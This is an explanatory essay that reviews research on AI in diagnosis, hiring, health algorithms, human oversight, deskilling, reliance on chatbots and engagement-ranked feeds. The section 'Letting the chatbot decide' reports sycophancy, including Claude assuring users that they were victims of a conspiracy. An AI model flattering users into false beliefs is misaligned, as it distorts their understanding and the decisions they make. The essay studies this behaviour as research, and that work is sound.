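A bail formula uses facts that a clerk has already entered, but a doctor also has to decide which facts to look for. Until recently, software was poor at that. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes a diagnostic system in which a program called an orchestrator runs a simulated panel of clinical experts. The orchestrator chooses what to ask about the patient's history, then which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive.

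Microsoft's AI diagnostic system scored 83% on 304 very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians scored 36%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without textbooks or online references scored 22%. On more typical emergency cases the system scored 80% and physicians 47%, so its advantage is not confined to obscure diseases. The advantage also did not come simply from ordering every available test, since a version designed to limit costs still scored 81% on the hard cases.

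However, the physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would usually call in a specialist for a baffling case. Real patients, unlike simulated ones, may also forget when the pain started or not mention how much they drink. EconoTimes points out that the scores do not show whether the system would improve anyone's treatment or health. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

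The gap was smaller in a study of real emergency cases with an older OpenAI model. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct in 67% of the 76 cases (about 51), compared with 55% (about 42) for physicians. The model worked from written records and did not treat patients.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied AI interviewers in a large field trial with a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The trial randomly assigned applicants to speak to a human recruiter, speak to an AI voice agent, or choose between them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, counts 53,660 applications in the two groups that had no choice. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, and a human recruiter made every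 hiring decision.

Of the applicants who spoke to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those who spoke to a recruiter. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

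The researchers credit the AI's consistency. It covered more of the required topics than recruiters did, while still following up on what each applicant said. This fits the argument in *Noise* that people doing the same job vary in their judgments. Fewer applicants also reported gender discrimination after AI interviews (3.30%) than after human ones (5.98%).

Part of the gain may have another explanation. Recruiters in the human group scored interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group reviewed interviews they had taken no part in. The trial therefore changed both who conducted the interview and whether the recruiter scoring it had been involved. Recruiters may score applicants more generously when they haven't conducted the interview, although generosity alone should have led to worse hires, and the hires were not worse.

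The AI had practical drawbacks too. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to it, and technical faults affected 7% of interviews. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* notes that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended, which is a reason to repeat the study elsewhere. AI may also be less suited to other kinds of conversation. Jabarian and Henkel cite research by Choi and colleagues in which AI agents were less effective than people at collecting debts by telephone.

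Defenders of automation can cite this trial as support for having AI gather information, but people still made the decisions. They also decided differently when the AI had conducted the interview, giving more weight to a standardised language test and less to the interview.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Every comparison so far assumes that the algorithm's target is the right one. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a case where the target was wrong. American health systems used a program to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

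The program predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. At the score where patients automatically qualified for extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

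The researchers worked with the program's maker on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced their measure of bias by 84%. Better forecasts of cost alone would not have helped, since those forecasts were already good. The fix was easy, as defenders of formulas would expect, but it came only after outsiders had obtained the records and thought to check them. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive its money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from the use of such tools.

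The Epic sepsis model failed for a different reason. Its target was sensible, but it predicted that target poorly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and measured how often it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random scoring would do this 50% of the time. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but the study found 63%.

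Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Even that overstates the benefit, because an alert is most useful when doctors have not yet noticed the infection. The model flagged 183 patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, or 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

In 2022 Epic released a revised model, which the Michigan figures do not cover. It relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Other sepsis software has done better. Adams, Henry and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 that patients at five hospitals were about 19% less likely to die if staff confirmed an alert from a system called TREWS within three hours. However, patients were not randomly assigned to a quick response, and staff who answer alerts quickly may give better care in other ways.

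Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that such failures follow a pattern. This is the paper behind Narayanan and Kapoor's survey of about 50 uses of prediction. It identifies seven flaws that keep recurring when an organisation trains a model to predict a person's future and then acts on the prediction:

1. A good prediction may not point to a good decision.
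2. The outcome in the data differs from the one people care about.
3. The people in the data differ from the people the model will score.
4. Many events in a person's life are hard to predict at all.
5. The model works worse for some groups, and adjusting the software does not remove the cause.
6. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the saving.
7. People change their behaviour to get a better score.

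The first flaw applies even to the bail research. Kleinberg and colleagues asked whom to jail, given a forecast of who would miss court. But some people miss court because they forget the date. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah found that text-message reminders in New York City cut missed appearances by 21%. The reminders went to people accused of minor offences, so the figure is not directly comparable with the algorithm's 25%. Still, a model that only ranks defendants by risk cannot compare jailing some of them with jailing nobody and sending reminders instead.

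Wang and colleagues would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the model. Defenders can fairly answer that most of the seven flaws also affect human decision-makers. A judge cannot foresee the future either, and a loan officer's experience also comes from past customers. The flaws are a good reason to test a model against the people it would replace, but they are only weak evidence that it will do worse.

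AI has improved a great deal since 2023, which probably matters most for the third and fourth flaws. A current model can read a caseworker's notes, whereas the older formulas used a few boxes on a form. The second flaw remains, because even a far more capable model would still rank patients by cost if it were trained on the same records to predict cost.

### Does human review help?

Regulators often respond to such failures by requiring a person to approve each decision, as Medicare's rules do for ending care. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, as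 a reviewer does, and there were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating something.

Whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone depended a good deal on which was more accurate to begin with. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. The people who knew more about birds than the AI also seem to have known when to ignore it. These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. If the pattern still holds, stronger models should have made human review less useful on many tasks since then.

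Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 850 right. A reviewer who overrides 60 of them at random will correct about 9 mistakes and spoil about 51 right answers, leaving 808 right. Her overrides help only if more than half of them are right, but the model is wrong in only 15% of cases. If the model improves and gets 950 right, its mistakes are harder to find, and 60 random overrides would correct about 3 and spoil about 57 right answers.

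A reviewer needs a way to tell which cases the model has got wrong, and that usually requires information the model lacks. The best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have had such information. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants whose files were similar, so the difference must lie in how they used information outside the file. In a survey, these judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

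Extra information can therefore make decisions worse. After a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence, the less accurate judges became more likely to jail low-risk people in unrelated cases. Angelova and colleagues also cite work by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse staff.

Child welfare provides a more encouraging example. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied workers who answered a hotline for reports of child maltreatment and decided which ones to investigate. A tool gave each case a risk score, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see that a score didn't fit. This resembles Meehl's broken leg example, except that the tool itself was faulty and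 the workers had no warning.

Human review of an algorithm becomes a formality when reviewers stop using what they can see for themselves, a problem known as automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 45%. The evidence against each wrong suggestion was on the screen. Experience evidently helps, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in most of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, which are the cases where a hospital would need their judgment.

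People also defer to algorithms for reasons that have little to do with trust. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* examined a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results suggest that recommendations work partly by changing the consequences of a decision for the judge who makes it. A judge who frees a defendant on the algorithm's advice can blame the algorithm if the defendant commits a crime.

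Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) finds that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution protected the judges more than the public.

A firm or court that wants human review to be more than a formality can give reviewers information that the model lacks. It can also record how their overrides turn out, which almost no one did for judges before economists studied the case files. A reviewer whose overrides are mostly mistakes should make fewer of them, and others might learn from the 10% who override well. A quota on overrides would limit those good reviewers as much as the rest.

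Even good records would not show when a reviewer was right to override an algorithm because its target was wrong, since all these studies judge overrides by that target or one very like it. Suppose a nurse finds a sick patient with a low predicted cost and recommends the patient for extra help anyway. Researchers who scored the nurse on how well her choices matched next year's spending would conclude that her discretion had made a good algorithm worse, even though she had noticed in one patient the mismatch between cost and need that Obermeyer and colleagues later found in the data.

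The objection is much weaker for bail, where the law rather than a software company chose the target, although an arrest record is also a proxy, since it reflects where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. The objection is strongest where the organisation that chose the target also gains from it, as an insurer does when the target is a short stay. The research on accuracy gives good reason to let a formula make the forecast, but somebody still has to check whether it forecasts the right thing. Reviewing cases one at a time is a poor way to check this, and Obermeyer and colleagues needed the records of nearly 50,000 patients to do it.

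| Claim | Evidence grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas usually predict a chosen outcome at least as well as experts | Moderate | 136 studies mostly agree, but only the bail research with judges who had advice covers real decisions |
| AI diagnosis would improve patients' care | Weak | Simulated cases and one small study of records, with no patient outcomes |
| AI interviews produce more hires without lowering their quality | Moderate | One large randomised trial, at one company |
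| An accurate tool can still choose the wrong people because its target is wrong | Moderate | A detailed study of a tool in wide use |
| Human overrides make an accurate algorithm's decisions worse on average | Moderate | One natural experiment with judges, supported by laboratory studies |
| Reviewers with information the tool lacks can improve on it | Moderate | Consistent observation of the best judges and of hotline workers |

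## Does relying on AI weaken people's judgement?

The hotline workers who ignored faulty risk scores could do so because they already knew how to read a family's records. A reviewer who has never learned to do that can only rely on the machine's answer. Human review of AI therefore depends on skills that people practise less when they use AI.

An experienced doctor may get worse at unaided work after months of help from software, and a trainee may never learn to work well without it. Both are examples of *deskilling*, which means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work. People can also keep their skills but let a chatbot decide for them.

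### Experienced doctors without the tool

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the software was used. The study compares unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%)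 afterwards. If the two groups of patients were alike, then in about one of every 17 patients examined, the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found.

The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software pay less attention without it. But the study is observational and has no comparison group, and the clinics' work changed in other ways that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. She also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking.

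Two of the study's other results make the fall harder to interpret. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. And with the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which was also lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors' attention had slipped so far that the software only partly made up for it, or the patients and the workload had changed, both on days with the software and on days without it.

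A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

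| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their apparent improvement afterwards almost disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination, because three of the doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

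The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary gains in experience could have hidden a loss. The results for the experienced doctors are also compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%.

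Direct evidence elsewhere in medicine is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested directly for deskilling, the Polish one.

Short randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading-comprehension problems, about half of them with AI, which the researchers then took away. On the last three problems, people who had lost the AI solved 76% on average, compared with 89% for people who had never had it. The AI group also skipped more problems. The paper's earlier experiments, in mathematics, had similar results.

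These people seem to have stopped trying as hard, since a few minutes of help can hardly destroy anyone's ability to read. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the same of the doctors they studied. If so, the problem is less serious than a lost skill, because attention may come back once people know they are on their own. A lapse in attention would still matter to a patient examined during it.

### Skills that people never acquire

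There is better evidence that AI can stop novices gaining skills than that it erodes skills people already have. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school. The trial covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some with neither. All then took a test without AI.

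KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Pupils with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems, but their test scores only matched those of pupils without AI. Homework was a fair measure of learning as long as pupils did it themselves. A teacher who judged these groups by their practice work would have ranked the ordinary ChatGPT group above the pupils without AI, who did better on the test.

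Experienced adults can be harmed in the same way when they learn something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report a randomised trial from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no obvious interest in finding such harm. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

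The programmers with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the others about two-thirds. That difference, 0.74 standard deviations, would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 23rd from the bottom. Using AI didn't save much time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. Anthropic gives averages of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

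The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Finding faults is also the skill people need to check AI-written code.

### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
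|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

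People who asked for explanations scored about as well as people who had no AI, or better. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods. Those who asked how the code worked may already have been more curious, so telling everyone else to ask the same questions might help less than the scores in the table imply.

Other studies point the same way. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a session in which they could ask for AI help. Their improvement was related to their effort, but not clearly to how often they asked for help, once the analysis allowed for effort and initial ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise for contests. Signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement, except among users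 on the rosters of two elite competitions. The paper's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to supplement their practice and weed out those who use it instead of practising. Both findings are correlations.

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the research on AI in education. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers they started with met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. They conclude that AI looks better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce their work, although neither use has consistent effects.

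In one of the most convincing studies in the review, Rismanchian and colleagues observed students' real habits rather than running an experiment. They examined an American online mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Some problems were plain text, which students could paste into a chatbot, and others relied on graphs, which were harder to enter. After the release, students spent less time on the text problems relative to the graph problems, and they did relatively worse on the text problems in supervised tests. A general decline in diligence would have affected both kinds of problem, so it can't easily explain the pattern.

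Some results also favour AI. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical subject with either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more both immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who mainly used it to draft their essays wrote better essays with its help, but lost that advantage when they wrote alone.

It is less clear how a school should design an AI tutor. The Turkish trial suggests that a tutor should withhold answers. But in a study of 199 American college students by Cao and colleagues, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation learned more than those who had to work through hints first. In a study of American middle-school pupils by Oreopoulos and colleagues, an AI tutor helped with the material pupils had practised only when the software made them answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, which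 makes it difficult to finish without learning anything.

Two much-quoted studies provide little evidence on whether relying on AI weakens people's judgement. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity while people wrote essays, and Zhou reports that the ChatGPT users showed the least engagement. Lower engagement during a task can show that the tool is doing some of the work, but not that the person's own ability is declining. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, office workers said they put in less mental effort when they used AI, but Shen and Tamkin point out that such surveys may not capture the causal effects of AI use.

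### Letting the chatbot decide

A person can hand over a decision without losing any skill. The largest study of this is *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, who used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. For example, someone who cares about a local forest might ask a chatbot to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If she submits a comment that does not express her view, she is disempowered in this sense, even though she could have written one that did.

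The researchers could rarely tell what someone's values were from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if the chatbot could distort the user's beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgements or important personal actions. Consulting a doctor has the same potential, because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. This doesn't harm most patients, so a high rate of potential disempowerment doesn't imply a high rate of harm.

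Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The main mechanism was sycophancy, as when Claude assured users that they were the victims of a conspiracy. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements and of users handing over actions each occurred in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

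Moderate cases were much more common in conversations about personal decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users kept returning to have Claude write every message to a romantic partner. Others asked it whether they were in the wrong, and accepted its verdict on a partner whose side it had never heard. These users let Claude make judgements for them, although they would have to live with the consequences.

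The researchers also found signs that harm had occurred. Users acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and regretted actions they had handed over to Claude in 0.018%. One user said of a message Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but they may have missed some, because someone who realises a month later that she ended a relationship on bad advice is unlikely to go back and tell the chatbot.

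The evidence of a rise over time comes from a different sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers can't say why. Users may have started to confide more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. A firm that relied on ratings would learn about the cases users regretted but miss the false beliefs.

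The study has other limits. The AI model's ratings were usually within one step of a human rater's, but the scale had only four steps, so some "severe" cases may have been moderate. The researchers saw only single conversations, not what happened afterwards. They also had no comparison with what the same people would have done after talking to a friend, who might also have flattered them.

When a professional leaves a decision to AI, other people may be harmed. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Sungu and colleagues that gave Turkish secondary teachers a general AI tool. The teachers mostly used it to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Their pupils' motivation fell, even though nobody had told the pupils about the AI. Test scores did not change significantly on average, but they fell among pupils of the weaker teachers, who may have been the least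 able to tell which materials needed more work.

### Where junior staff learn

People usually learn professional judgement by doing simple work under someone who corrects it. A junior lawyer reads hundreds of dull contracts before advising on a difficult one. If firms give the dull contracts to AI and stop hiring juniors, they save money now but may find in 15 years that nobody has learned to do the difficult work. Catalini and colleagues argue that checking AI's output takes human experience, so the firms would run short of people who can check it just as they came to rely more on AI.

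A firm may cut these posts even if it sees the danger. Suppose a junior lawyer costs $80,000 a year and software can do her work for $5,000. Employing her for three years costs an extra $225,000. The experience makes her worth $400,000 more to any employer, but there is an even chance that she will leave. The firm expects to gain only $200,000, so it buys the software, although training her would have created $175,000 more than it cost. Rival firms make the same calculation, and each hopes to hire people trained by others.

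Shen and Tamkin give some support for the early steps of this argument. They cite several studies that, like the call-centre one, found the largest gains among less experienced workers, who most need to learn. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" that let consultants without technical training do data science, though they could not continue to do it without the AI.

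The later steps are a forecast, and there are reasonable objections to it. Trainees can accept lower pay in return for experience, and governments already subsidise the training of doctors. Reading hundreds of dull contracts may also be a slow way to learn. A chatbot could set a trainee harder cases and explain her mistakes at once, and the better results in the Stanford review suggest this could work for knowledge. It is less likely to teach her to take responsibility for decisions, because her mistakes in invented cases don't harm a real client.

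### Calculators and satellite navigation

Defenders of AI often reply that people have given up skills before without regretting it. Few adults do long division by hand, and few drivers can plan a route across an unfamiliar city from a paper map. *Who's in Charge?* accepts part of this, using the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but gains GPS. She has lost a skill but is no less able to see the world accurately or to go where she wants.

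The comparison with earlier tools works well where a tool is reliable and readily available, or where anyone can see that it has gone wrong. A calculator almost never makes a mistake, and its user still decides what to calculate. Satellite navigation does make mistakes, but the drivers in Marseille who followed it into the harbour needed no special training to recognise the error. Much of AI's work in mathematics may come to resemble the calculator's, since ordinary software can check a formal proof.

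Relying on AI works badly where people need the skill they are losing to check the tool. If the software misses an adenoma, the patient cannot tell, and neither can a doctor who has stopped looking carefully. If the software became much better than any unaided doctor, the loss of skill would matter only when the software was switched off. The software in the Polish clinics was not that good, since doctors using it found adenomas no more often than they had without it a few months before.

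The comparison with satellite navigation also fails when the user asks AI to choose the goal. Satellite navigation finds the way to an address the driver has chosen. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband is asking it what she should want, and its answer would not be her own judgement however accurate the chatbot became.

| Claim | Evidence grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts get worse at unaided work after using AI | Weak | One observational study with other possible causes, and a later trial that found no significant change |
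| Students learn less when AI produces their work | Moderate | A large school trial and a study of a mathematics platform agree, but results elsewhere vary |
| Using AI for explanations or hints preserves learning | Moderate | Several randomised studies found no loss or a gain, though students often chose how to use it |
| Some people hand personal decisions to chatbots | Moderate | Consistent observation of 1.5 million conversations, all with one company's chatbot |
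| Handing over those decisions harms the people who do it | Weak | Mostly potential harm, with few confirmed cases and no comparison group |
| Cutting junior posts will leave too few people with good judgement | Argument only | A forecast about careers that have barely begun |

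## Do engagement-ranked feeds harm users and politics?

Instagram and X use software to order the posts each user sees. Users seldom think of that order as a choice anyone made, whereas people who ask a chatbot whether they were in the wrong know they have asked for an opinion. The companies rank posts by predicted engagement, which critics believe makes people angrier and less happy. Researchers have tested much of this criticism on real users, and in March 2026 two American juries ruled on related claims.

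### How a feed ranks posts

The posts in a feed come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. In a simple version of the firm's formula, each prediction about the user's behaviour has its own weight (*a*, *b* or *c*):

score = (*a* × chance of a click) + (*b* × chance of a reply) + (*c* × expected minutes of viewing)

Suppose clicks and minutes each have a weight of 1, and the firm is deciding how much a reply should count.

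| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score if *b* = 1 | Score if *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin describes her new job | 10% | 2% | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| A stranger insults the other party's voters | 8% | 9% | 0.2 | 0.37 | 1.18 |

All of these predictions could be accurate. The insult ranks first in the last column only because the firm counted one reply as much as ten clicks, and it could have set that weight without anyone there wanting more insults.

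In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that systems that predict behaviour generally favour this kind of post. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic reactions from slower, deliberate thought. Fast reactions are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained on clicks mostly learns to provoke them. A user might click on every story about a celebrity's divorce and still say, if asked that evening, that she would have preferred to read something else. Her clicks are a proxy for what she wants, and by Goodhart's law a proxy becomes less reliable when a system optimises for it.

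Lerman offers an argument without new data, but other researchers have found some of what she predicts. She cites an audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues as evidence that ranking by engagement can amplify divisive posts while leaving users less satisfied. Stray, Baker and colleagues add in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) that users in Milli's study felt angry or sad when they saw the political tweets Twitter recommended. They also cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, which showed that toxic content causes more engagement.

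A ranking also affects the data that the next ranking will use. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, people chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but the hits varied widely between identical versions of the site, and a song's quality did not predict its success well. An early lead put a song near the top, where more people noticed it.

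D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues modelled the same process with political news in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). In their model, each click on an article adds one point to its popularity, and a "highlight", which stands for a like or a share, can add up to 100 more. Suppose 60 people click on a moderate article and 3 of them highlight it, while 40 click on an extreme article and 12 highlight it. The moderate article leads by 60 points to 40 if only clicks count, but the extreme article leads by 1,240 to 360 if each highlight adds the full 100 points.

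In tests by D'Ignazi and colleagues, people with extreme views highlighted more, so a few of them could determine what everyone else saw. Personalisation strengthened the effect, because moderate right-wing users shared a list with the far right and no longer with the centre or the left. In an experiment with human participants, a strongly personalised ranking that heavily rewarded highlights led people to click on more extreme and polarised news than a neutral ranking did. The researchers measured what people read, though, and people can read a lot of angry news without changing their minds.

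### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with *chronological* ones, which show the newest posts first (Guess and colleagues, 2023). These users saw substantially different amounts of political content and used the platforms less. But the experiment had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation, according to *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Stray and colleagues list other large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that cut reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements, none of which changed polarisation either.

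Most of these studies measured *affective polarisation*, which is warmth towards one's own political side combined with hostility towards the other. It differs from disagreement about policy, since someone with moderate views on tax can still loathe the other party's voters. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) and taking the gap between the two ratings. A person who gives her own party 80 and the other 25 has a gap of 55 points.

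The Meta results are good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that ranking keeps people angry day to day and they calm down when it stops. They are weaker evidence that ranking never had any effect, because most participants would have used ranked feeds for years by 2020, and removing the ranking may not have undone its effects.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking on X without the company's help. Volunteers installed a browser extension that found posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy and moved them up or down the feed. According to a summary by D'Ignazi and colleagues, affective polarisation rose when these posts moved up and fell when they moved down.

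The change was about 2.1 points on the 100-point scale after ten days. Stray and colleagues put the average rise in the United States at about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so ten days of a milder feed offset roughly three and a half years of it. This comparison may slightly overstate the benefit, because the national rise has lasted and the experiment's effect might not.

Piccardi's result does not contradict Meta's. A chronological feed removes the ranking but still shows any hostile posts from accounts the user follows, whereas Piccardi's extension targeted hostile posts directly.

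### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching an algorithmic feed on as well as off, whereas the Meta experiment had only tested switching it off. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The researchers recruited 4,965 active American users, recorded which feed each had been using, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the same feed. The table shows some of the results, including opinions on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and on Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president.

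| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Thought the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
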